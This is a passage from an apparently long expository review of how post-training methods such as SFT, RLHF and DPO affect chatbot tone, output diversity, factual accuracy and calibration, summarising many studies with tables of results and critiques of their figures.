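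Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, tested that assumption by measuring how humanlike a text sounds. Their score uses GPT-2, an old language model, to compare the probability of the text after "he said" or "she said" with its probability after "it said":

HumT = log [P(text after "he said" or "she said") / P(text after "it said")]

The measure gives "Hello!" a score above zero, because people usually say it, and gives a piece of computer code a score below zero. Its scores agreed reasonably well with the judgements of four human annotators. High-scoring replies tended to sound socially close to the user (correlation 0.87) and warm (0.45).

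Chatbot replies scored lower than human answers to the same prompts, but higher than ordinary web text. Cheng and colleagues conclude that chatbots get their humanlike tone in post-training. Part of the difference from web text may come from the setting, since a reply addresses someone and most web pages don't.

The researchers then scored pairs of replies from five collections of preferences. In all five, the preferred replies were slightly less humanlike on average. The gap was largest in PRISM, at about 4%. Replies to greetings were the exception, with the preferred ones 3% more humanlike, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Not all of the preferences came from paid trainers. One collection contains votes by visitors to a public website, and another, UltraFeedback, contains judgements by an AI model.

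Many of the pairs also set a strong model against a weak one. In one pair, where the model was asked its age, people preferred a reply explaining that it was an AI to one claiming to be 30 years old. They may have objected to the false claim rather than the tone. To separate these objections, Cheng and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama 3 chat model on 500 pairs in which the less humanlike reply had won. New participants then compared its replies with the original model's. They preferred the less humanlike version 40% of the time and the original 36%, too small a difference to count as a preference. Some called the original friendly and engaging, while others found it wordy or disliked an AI saying it was sorry.

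People in these studies neither demanded a humanlike tone nor strongly disliked it. Ordinary preference data seems an unlikely source for it, since a second model that the researchers trained on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs also became less humanlike. Developers' tests, however, may encourage a humanlike tone. The chat part of RewardBench, a common test for reward models, counts a reply beginning "Sure, I can help with that!" as better than one that answers directly.

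### Variety between answers

A chatbot asked for the same story 16 times gives stories that are much more alike than a base model's. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) examined which stage of training causes this. They used models based on LLaMA 7B, trained either to summarise Reddit posts or to follow general instructions, and generated 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs. They measured how many different phrases the outputs contained, how much they differed in meaning and how often they contradicted each other.

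RLHF produced substantially less varied answers to the same input than SFT did, and on some measures its answers to different inputs were also more alike. Both results fit the two-reply formula, since the researchers used a small β of 0.05 for their summarisation models. In exchange, the RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, as judged by GPT-4.

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, so their main result doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety at every stage of OLMo 3's post-training, again with 16 answers per prompt. OLMo 3 has a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level, averaged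 over 15 tasks.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

SFT removed the most variety in both Think and Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger loss in Think to its demonstrations, which came from only two other models. DPO had a larger effect on Instruct than on Think, as Instruct's SFT data came from more sources and left more variety to remove. When Ai2, the developer of OLMo, skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, 93% of the variety remained. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) studied a different set of open models writing stories and also found that SFT narrowed the output most, while DPO and PPO narrowed it further by similar amounts.

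The trained models mostly lost variety in meaning. On story prompts, the Think model's stories became more alike while their wording became more varied. However, the researchers ran the base model with less randomness than its developers recommend, which may have made it repeat itself. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of the drop in variety also came from having fewer wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a programming test and 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

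### Models and documents as sources of style

Hardly any of the OLMo 3 data in these experiments came from paid trainers. According to Karouzos and colleagues, other models wrote most of the SFT examples: QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 for Think, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources for Instruct. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 comparisons in which a large Qwen model wrote the "preferred" reply and a very small one wrote the "rejected" reply, on the assumption that the larger model's would be better. A GPT model judged another 125,000. Training on the first kind pushes the chatbot towards whatever the large model does more than the small one, including its style, though no one has said they prefer it.

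Headers and lists can come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as Gudibande and colleagues showed with imitation models. Wang and colleagues found that formatting increased further after direct preference optimization (DPO). That increase may reflect a human preference amplified by training, but one of their three models, OLMo 3, was trained on comparisons that came from models rather than people. Formatting is also hard to measure in a base model, which needs worked examples before it answers reliably and may copy their layout. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) therefore gives base models the same examples with and without lists and bold text.

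Trainers' tastes can still reach such a model at second hand, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with human feedback before others used its text.

Companies also write down the voice they want. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that the company revised several times in 2025, covers style as well as safety and includes instructions to be clear and direct and not to flatter users. When OpenAI first published it in 2024, the company planned to use it as guidance for the people who label data for RLHF. A company can also apply such a document without human trainers. In January 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a new constitution that describes the character it wants Claude to have. The company explained that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible replies. This is a form of AI feedback, in which the company chooses the trait and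 a model judges which reply shows it best.

Developers can also adjust a chatbot's style after training with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. In the May 2025 prompt for Claude 4, it told the model not to open a reply by praising the user's question and to avoid lists in casual conversation. A company that builds its own product on the same model writes a different prompt, so its customers may see a different style.

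## Factual errors before and after training

Some of the training stages that give a chatbot its style make it wrong more often, and others make it wrong less often. Whether a study finds more or fewer errors after training can depend on the test, the wording of the prompt and whether a refusal counts as an error. OpenAI's results for InstructGPT mostly favour human feedback, but they also vary with these factors.

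### InstructGPT, stage by stage

Ouyang and colleagues report that on customers' tasks that called for only the supplied information, such as summarising, GPT-3 made something up in 41% of its replies and InstructGPT in 21%. OpenAI's announcement gives rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The paper and the announcement probably average over different versions of InstructGPT, which would explain the gap between 21% and 17.2%.

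SFT therefore accounted for all of the improvement, and InstructGPT invented information more than twice as often as the SFT model did. This may be partly because the SFT model learned to write short replies, which leave less room for invention. The demonstrations that contractors wrote for their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that very short replies explained the SFT model's low toxicity scores.

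On a public test called TruthfulQA, the stages had the opposite effects. The test has 817 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A model that imitates what people write online may repeat the misconception. OpenAI counted only answers that were both true and informative, so "I have no comment" did not count. In the announcement, GPT-3 scored 22.4%, the SFT model 20.6% and InstructGPT 41.3%.

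Ouyang and colleagues give a fuller breakdown for the largest models, using automatic judges they trained to rate the answers. Each prompt began with six worked examples, which helped GPT-3 answer in the expected form.

| Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| SFT | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| InstructGPT | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |

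SFT cut false answers by 23 percentage points, but mostly by replacing them with uninformative ones. InstructGPT gave far more answers that were both true and useful. This is good evidence that training on preferences can make a model more accurate, at least about misconceptions. The pretraining text probably contained both the misconception and its correction, and trainers who knew the correction could reward it without looking anything up. They are much less likely to know a fact such as the population of an obscure town.

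The advantage depended on the prompt. When the researchers kept the worked examples and added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, 39.0% of InstructGPT's answers were false, compared with 14.8% of the SFT model's. InstructGPT still gave more answers that were both true and informative, 31.5% against 20.6%. With the same prompt, a version of InstructGPT that OpenAI trained without mixing in pretraining text gave false answers 5.6% of the time.

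TruthfulQA may also favour InstructGPT, because its creators chose many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong. On the remaining questions, however, the improvement was only a couple of percentage points smaller. Model size mattered more, since in human evaluations the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model in the table on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, but they started InstructGPT's reinforcement learning from a separate model, trained on the demonstrations for only two epochs with some pretraining text mixed in. Gekhman and colleagues later found that many epochs of fine-tuning can reduce factual accuracy. The lighter fine-tuning could therefore explain some of the difference between the SFT model and InstructGPT, and OpenAI's figures can't separate its effect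 from that of reinforcement learning.

### The alignment tax

Human feedback also made the model worse at some standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", meaning the performance a developer gives up on other tasks to get a model that follows instructions. The table shows three of the tests they used. In SQuADv2, the model answers a question from a passage or states that the answer isn't there. DROP has questions about a passage that may require counting or comparing numbers. The third test is French-to-English translation. The scores measure how closely the model's words match a reference answer. Every model was given worked examples.

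| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Reinforcement learning on its own lowered all three scores considerably. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by also training the model on pretraining text during reinforcement learning, with eight pretraining examples for every reply the model wrote. This didn't noticeably change how much trainers liked the replies.

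Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model, a seemingly simpler remedy, didn't work. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its usual value on the smallest model, the losses remained and the reward fell sharply. The penalty compares the trained and starting models only on replies to customers' prompts, which probably exercised few of the abilities that these tests measure.

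Some of the tax reflects a change of format instead of a lost ability. Without worked examples, SFT lowered the DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8. With examples, the SFT model scored about the same as GPT-3, so it could still do the task when the prompt showed what an answer should look like. Zero-shot tests, which give no examples, can therefore exaggerate the damage. They can also make a chat model look too good compared with its base model, if the base model could give the right answer but continues the question instead of replying.

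A lower score on these tests doesn't necessarily mean more false statements either, since chatty wording alone can reduce the overlap with a short reference answer.

### Opposite results on TruthfulQA

In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI reported another improvement on TruthfulQA, this time on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, an earlier chat model, but improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI tested the base model both with and without worked examples, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain the whole gain. It published no result for SFT alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from demonstrations and how much from preferences.

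Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found the reverse on multiple-choice questions from the same test. They used Llama 7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The training data was about 100,000 pairs of replies that Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies, then trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Accuracy fell in every case, and the initial fine-tuning (SFT) caused most of the fall.

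In the text of their paper, Li and colleagues report an average decrease in truthfulness of 25%, but in the figure caption they write that it "slightly decreases". Both can be true if the 25% is a proportion of the original score, which is how they report their ethics result. In that test, where the models had to recognise wrong actions, the average failure rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with reinforcement learning and 40.3% with DPO. The average drop is about 17.5 percentage points, which they report as a 31% improvement because it is 31% of the original 56.8%. They also report that stereotypical bias rose by 150%, which would be impossible in percentage points on a scale that ends at 100%.

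The 25% is therefore almost certainly relative too. A model that started with 32% of its answers correct would end with 24%, a loss of eight points. With four or five options per question, random guessing would get 20% to 25% right. Both descriptions can fit such a result, though "slightly" is too weak a word for a loss that would leave this model doing no better than guessing.

The way the researchers collected answers may have added to the fall. They asked each model to repeat the correct option, so a model that discussed the question without repeating any option would score nothing. Before training, the models followed this format 91.8% to 100% of the time, but Li and colleagues give no such figures for the trained models. In one published example, a model is asked whether more people are alive today or have died in the past. Its answer begins with the number of the correct option, then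 states the opposite of that option.

Multiple-choice tests also leave out much of what people mean when they say a chatbot makes things up. The model can't invent a date or a source when it has to pick from a list, and the list normally has no option for "I don't know". Open answers can show whether a model invents facts or admits it doesn't know, but someone has to judge them, and a long answer can contain several true claims and one false one. InstructGPT's results came from open answers and GPT-4's from multiple choice, and both models improved, so the format alone can't explain why Li and colleagues found a decline.

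Li and colleagues' models were much smaller, which may matter since the smallest InstructGPT model didn't clearly benefit either. They expect similar trends in larger models but didn't test any. Their training data also differed. During SFT, their models imitated replies written by another language model, and people had compared those replies for helpfulness and harmlessness but not specifically for truth. The fall during SFT resembles what Gudibande and colleagues found when they trained models to copy ChatGPT. Li and colleagues also estimated that a few training examples accounted for most of the effect of SFT on the largest Pythia model's truthfulness.

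In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) observed that standard post-training did not make models more accurate and often led them to state more false facts. They looked for causes in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and traced part of the problem to demonstrations containing information the model hadn't learned, much as Schulman had argued.

### Wrong answers in place of refusals

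In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (a different team from the one behind LIMA) tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and BLOOM, a family of open models. The tasks were addition, anagrams, science questions, questions about cities, and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. A typical city question was to name the most populous city less than 27 km from Toronto. The researchers worded each question 15 ways, and a program classified about 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

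José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, described the result for newer, post-trained models as "more correct, but also more incorrect", according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. These models gave more incorrect answers because they avoided far fewer questions. Avoidance almost disappeared with GPT-4.

Errors became more common as the tasks grew harder, but the share of questions the models avoided answering mostly stayed flat or rose only a little. Even on the easiest questions, no LLaMA model answered 60% correctly in any of the five areas, after the researchers adjusted for guessing in the science test.

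The "avoidant" category, however, includes both admissions of ignorance and text unrelated to the question. If a base model responds to an anagram with three more anagrams, the program counts this as avoidance, although the model hasn't recognised any limit to its knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found that base models often produced such unusable text, so some of the drop in avoidance only means that the models had learned to answer questions. When post-trained models did avoid a question, they admitted ignorance more often than base models did. The researchers call this a positive trend, but it was inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall drop.

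The GPT results also mix the effects of size and training. The earliest model has 350 million parameters and several later ones have 175 billion. Larger base models, with no post-training, gave more incorrect answers than smaller ones, so greater size alone can lead a model to answer wrongly where a smaller one would avoid answering. Text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, two of the models between GPT-3 and the first one trained with reinforcement learning, had only supervised training.

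To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions that shared the same pretraining, in three sizes of Llama 2 and six of BLOOM. Post-training again came with less avoidance and more errors. But the BLOOM developers had fine-tuned their models on a collection of tasks without using human preferences, and Meta had given the Llama 2 chat models SFT, reinforcement learning and safety training together. The experiment is good evidence that post-training can replace refusals with errors, but it can't show that trainers' preferences cause this.

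In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues give dozens of examples of similar problems in later models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They describe these as anecdotal, so the examples can't show how often the later models fail.

### Counting a thousand answers

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a paper from October 2026, compares several training methods meant to reduce factual errors. It tests the models on 1,000 short factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset. The table shows results for the starting model and for the same model after the supervised stage of three methods, before any reinforcement learning.

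| Training in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) | Correct | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 154 | 812 |
| FAITH | 46 | 953 | 1 |
| FactGRPO | 54 | 530 | 416 |
| FLAME | 29 | 111 | 860 |

FAITH's supervised stage raised the number of correct answers by 12 and the number of wrong answers by 799. As a share of all questions, correct answers rose from 3.4% to 4.6% and wrong answers from 15.4% to 95.3%. Accuracy on attempted questions, which shows how far to trust an answer the model gives, fell from 18.1% to 4.6%. Whether accuracy rose or fell therefore depends on whether unattempted questions are counted.

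Which model is better depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. The totals are

starting model: 34 − 154c

after FAITH's supervised stage: 46 − 953c

The trained model scores higher only if 12 is greater than 799c, so c must be below about 0.015. A user would have to consider about 67 wrong answers less harmful than one correct answer is useful. Many benchmarks set c to zero, and the trained model scores higher on those.

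A single combined score may not reveal a rise in errors. The paper also reports an F score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the attempted ones. After FactGRPO's supervised stage, the F score rose from 0.057 to 0.068 even though the number of errors more than tripled.

FactGRPO's supervised stage made the model answer more questions on SimpleQA but fewer on TruthfulQA, so results from only one of these tests would be misleading about how willing the model is to answer. On TruthfulQA, the share of unanswered questions rose from 10.8% to 36.5%. Wrong answers fell from 47.6% to 39.9%, but correct ones fell much further, from 41.6% to 23.6%.

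These methods differ from ordinary training on trainers' preferences, and SimpleQA was extremely hard for the starting model. When a model answers more often on easier questions, a larger share of the extra answers will be right. The rise in correct answers in Zhou and colleagues' tests was also a benefit, and a user who can easily check answers may prefer a model that attempts more questions.

### Newer models

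Error rates in the system cards that developers publish with new models in 2026 can't isolate the effect of human feedback either. A system card mainly describes the finished model and may compare it with an earlier finished model. The new model could make fewer factual errors because of more pretraining, better demonstrations, different preferences, longer reasoning or access to a search engine, or because it refuses more questions. To attribute a change to human feedback, a developer would have to test the same model immediately before and after that stage, with the same prompts and tools, and report refusals separately.

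The effect of trainers' rankings on accuracy is harder to isolate in reasoning models, because their developers often add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares pairs of models with and without large-scale training of this kind, including DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and concludes that the reasoning models hallucinate more. However, developers fine-tuned the smaller reasoning models on text written by DeepSeek-R1 instead of using reinforcement learning, so those pairs show only that a reasoning style can accompany more errors. Either way, a rise in errors in a recent model may have nothing to do with trainers' rankings.

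OLMo 3 Instruct allows a better comparison because Ai2 published the model after each stage. *Stick to What You Know*, a paper from August 2026, checks the claims in long answers from the 7-billion-parameter version. It reports that the model made more claims that the evidence supported after DPO than after SFT, and also refused more often. The final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, further raised the share of supported claims.

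Training OLMo 3 on preferences increased both useful information and refusals, which differs from the pattern Zhou and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards was also accompanied by better factual accuracy, so it need not have the effect that *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* describes. But most of OLMo 3's preference comparisons came from other models instead of paid trainers. A preference stage can therefore improve accuracy, but it is unclear whether trainers' rankings would have done the same.

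## Confidence: why wrong answers come to sound certain

Training can change how certain a model's wrong answers sound without changing how many there are. This matters because users who can tell which answers are guesses know which ones to check.

A model's confidence can mean the probability it gives an answer or the certainty it expresses in words, such as "definitely", "perhaps" or "I'm 80% sure". A developer can calculate the probability from the token probabilities or estimate it by asking the same question many times. Users normally see only the words, which can differ a great deal from the probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The changing answers suggest that no date had a high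 probability, but the model gave a definite date each time.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here N is the total number of answers and nₘ is the number in group m. In this invented example, a model answers ten questions and gets six right.

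| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points | 6 points |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 10 points | 4 points |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 20 points | 4 points |

The last column adds up to 14 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.14. The bottom row adds to the error even though the model's confidence was too low there.

Suppose training leaves all ten answers unchanged but raises the model's confidence in each to 95%. They fall into one group with 60% accuracy, and the ECE rises to 0.35. The model still makes four errors, but users can no longer rely on its confidence to find them. The same would be true if the model gave every answer 60% confidence, yet its ECE would be zero, so some researchers also measure whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

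### Why prediction rewards accurate probabilities

When a base model learns to predict text, both too much and too little confidence increase its loss. Suppose that a certain sentence continues with "1969" in 70% of training documents and with "1968" in the other 30%. If the model gives "1969" a probability of p and "1968" the rest, its average loss is

−0.7 · log p − 0.3 · log(1 − p)

The average loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, falls to a minimum of 0.61 at p = 0.7, and rises to 0.93 at p = 0.95. Overconfidence raises the average loss because, at p = 0.95, the model incurs a loss of 3.0 every time "1968" turns up.

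*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends this argument to whole replies. Suppose a developer multiplied the probabilities of all the replies a model considers likely by the same factor, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to one. If the model were overconfident about those replies as a group, a factor slightly below one would lower the loss. A well-trained base model should have no such easy improvement left, so it should be roughly calibrated for that group. This is weaker than a low ECE, which requires a match at every level of confidence.

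A calibrated base model can still make many errors. By the paper's estimate, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its pretraining text appear only once. Calibration here means agreement with the training text, so the model may give a probability of about a third to a misconception that a third of web pages repeat.

Reinforcement learning on a reward model does not push a model towards accurate probabilities in any comparable way. In the exp(reward/β) solution, a modest difference in reward can raise a reply's probability from 50% to 98%, whether or not the reply is correct. The effect on calibration depends on which answers the reward model scores highly. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of 100 questions and is right on 70 of them. If training raises the correct answer to 98% every time, the model becomes more accurate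 and its higher confidence is justified. If training instead raises the top answer to 98%, right or wrong, the model still gets 30 questions wrong and its ECE rises from zero to 0.28.

GPT-4 is an early example of lost calibration. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI charted the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, using the probabilities it gave to options A to D. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints the charts and describes the pretrained model as well calibrated, in contrast to models after post-training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF also generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities. But OpenAI reported that RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, so the same training can make a model more accurate on one test and less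 calibrated on another.

### Confident errors in newer models

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison of five open base models and their instruction-tuned versions (the finished chat models). They tested them on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and PopQA, which covers both famous and little-known subjects. They measured each model's confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in its most probable answer.

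The table shows the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. The last two columns show what share of all answers at that confidence level were wrong, calculated from the researchers' counts of correct and incorrect answers.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
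| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the tuned models as in the base models. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.017–0.097 in the base models to 0.262–0.400 in the tuned ones. The multiples are large partly because the base models made very few confident errors. Qwen3 8B's 35-fold increase, for example, started from 50 in more than 22,000 questions. The tuned models also gave two to four times as many confident answers overall, and most of those were correct, but the share of confident answers that were wrong rose three- to tenfold.

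The 95% threshold applies to the average probability per token. For a three-token name just above it, the probability of the whole name may be only 86%. Even a calibrated model could therefore get more than 5% of these answers wrong, though it would be very unlikely to get a quarter of them wrong.

Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors by hand and confirmed 493, including a claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*. When the researchers asked the tuned models the same questions ten more times with some randomness, the models repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. This weakens a common way of finding errors, asking a question several times and seeing whether the answers disagree. One such check scored 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

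### The test without chat formatting

The base and tuned models received different prompts. The base models' prompts began with two solved questions, asking who wrote *1984* and what the capital of France is. The tuned models received the question alone, in their usual chat format. Huang and colleagues tested whether the chat format caused the extra confidence by giving three tuned models the question without that format.

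| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, no chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The researchers write in their introduction that tuned models without chat formatting still made 4.1 to 6.0 times as many confident errors as base models, but their table gives a range of 4.1 to 13.7, with Mistral at the top. They attribute most of the increase to changes in the model's parameters rather than the format. The counts don't support this well, because dropping the format removed about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen3 and 85% for Llama 3. The bare prompt also lacked the two solved questions in the base model's prompt, so the two still didn't match. Some overconfidence clearly remains without chat formatting, but the test can't show how much of the original increase came from training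 alone.

Other figures in the paper conflict too. Qwen3 8B goes from 50 confident errors to 1,768 in one table and from 92 to 924 in another, though both tables are supposed to cover the same questions. Tuning lowers every model's accuracy in one table but raises accuracy in another. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is the same in every comparison of a base model with its finished chat version.

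### Which stage adds the confidence

Human feedback is only one part of such models' post-training. To separate the stages, Huang and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developer published a version after each stage.

| Stage of Tülu 3 | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% |
| SFT | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 12% |
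| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 852 | 13% |

Every stage added confident errors, including the last, which used no preference data. The increase after SFT is harder to reconcile with theory, because SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. Repeated training on the same demonstrations may explain it. Once a model has memorised a demonstration, it can lower its loss by giving the exact wording a probability close to 100%, but this doesn't teach it how often it is right on new questions.

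The researchers attribute the increase after DPO to its loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected replies widens. If many people judged the same pair of replies and split 60 to 40, the loss would be lowest at a modest gap, but most pairs have only one judgement, which counts as a 100% preference. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a limit on the gap.

Their experiment with repeated training fits this explanation. They trained Mistral's chat model with DPO for up to ten passes through the same comparisons. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, then dropped to 2,137 after the tenth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, in which an AI model made the judgements, so the result reflects the training method more than the tastes of paid trainers.

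### Hedges and plain statements

Trainers have a more direct influence on wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied the wording of nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They used 284 multiple-choice questions and 49 prompts, most of which asked the model to express its certainty or explain its reasoning.

With an ordinary prompt, the models rarely expressed certainty or doubt. Across the other prompts, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% contained a hedge. The certain answers were right only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers and 25% for random guessing. The wording therefore gave readers some information about accuracy, but it was not a reliable guide.

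The researchers then compared models from different stages of training. GPT-3's base model and text-davinci-002, which had only supervised fine-tuning, hedged more often than they expressed certainty. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, did the reverse. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same way, although Meta had used both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF on the chat versions.

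A reward model from the open project OpenAssistant gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between certainty and hedges implies a 94% preference for certainty. The pattern was far weaker in the comparisons used to train the model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and expressions of certainty in 2.95% and 2.72% respectively. So people didn't favour expressions of certainty, but they did slightly disfavour hedges. The reward model seems to have exaggerated that dislike of hedges, much as other reward models exaggerated a preference for length.

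There are two reasons for caution. Zhou and colleagues scored only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", without an answer, and a reward model may treat complete replies differently. People may also have rejected hedged texts because of their errors rather than their hedging, since hedged answers were more often wrong in the researchers' own test.

A model can seem certain without claiming to be. In another experiment, 25 people in the United States saw questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after a plain opening, about as often as after "I'm certain". When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Training that removes hedges may therefore make users trust a model's errors more, even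 if it adds no claims of certainty.

Confident errors also had lasting effects. In a game of 50 rounds, new participants saw full answers and learned after each round whether they had been right to rely on the AI. One group saw five confidently worded errors in the first 20 rounds. In later rounds, when the AI's wording again matched its accuracy, they made the right choice 86% of the time. Another group, which instead saw five correct answers with unnecessary hedges, later made the right choice 98% of the time.

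### Confidence as a number

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues tested whether reward models score replies higher for stating high confidence. They made two copies of each reply from a standard set and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each, with a high number (7 to 10) in one copy and a low number (0 to 3) in the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the reply was the worse one in its original pair. Comparisons used in training rarely contain such numbers, so the reward models were probably generalising from something related, perhaps assertive wording or text in which a higher number is a better rating.

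Leng and colleagues also asked models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10, before and after preference training. The ratings from a Llama 3 model trained with PPO and a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO both shifted towards the top of the scale, while the SFT versions had used a wider range.

The effect on calibration was less consistent. The researchers write that PPO worsened it, but their results for Llama 3 show a lower ECE after PPO in nine of twelve tests. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 as accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that its average stated confidence was about 98% before PPO and nearly 100% afterwards, so ECE fell because the model was right more often. For Mistral 7B, accuracy changed little in most tests and ECE usually rose slightly.

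In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) compared how assertive a model's wording was with an estimate of its internal certainty. They had GPT-4 assess political statements from a collection of 12,800 fact-checked by the website PolitiFact. To measure assertiveness automatically, they developed a method using human ratings of 800 texts from several sources. GPT-4's explanations were much too assertive when its internal certainty was low, and assertiveness was only weakly related to certainty overall. GPT-4 was already a finished chat model, so the finding can't show which stage of training caused this mismatch.

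### Asking a trained model how sure it is

Tian and colleagues found that much of a model's information about what it knows is still available after RLHF. They tested five finished chat models and measured confidence in two ways. First, they asked each question ten times and took the share of replies that gave the most common answer. Second, they asked the model to give an answer and the probability that it was correct. The table shows the ECE for both methods on trivia questions and on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

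| Model | Trivia, repeated answers | Trivia, stated confidence | Misconceptions, repeated answers | Misconceptions, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
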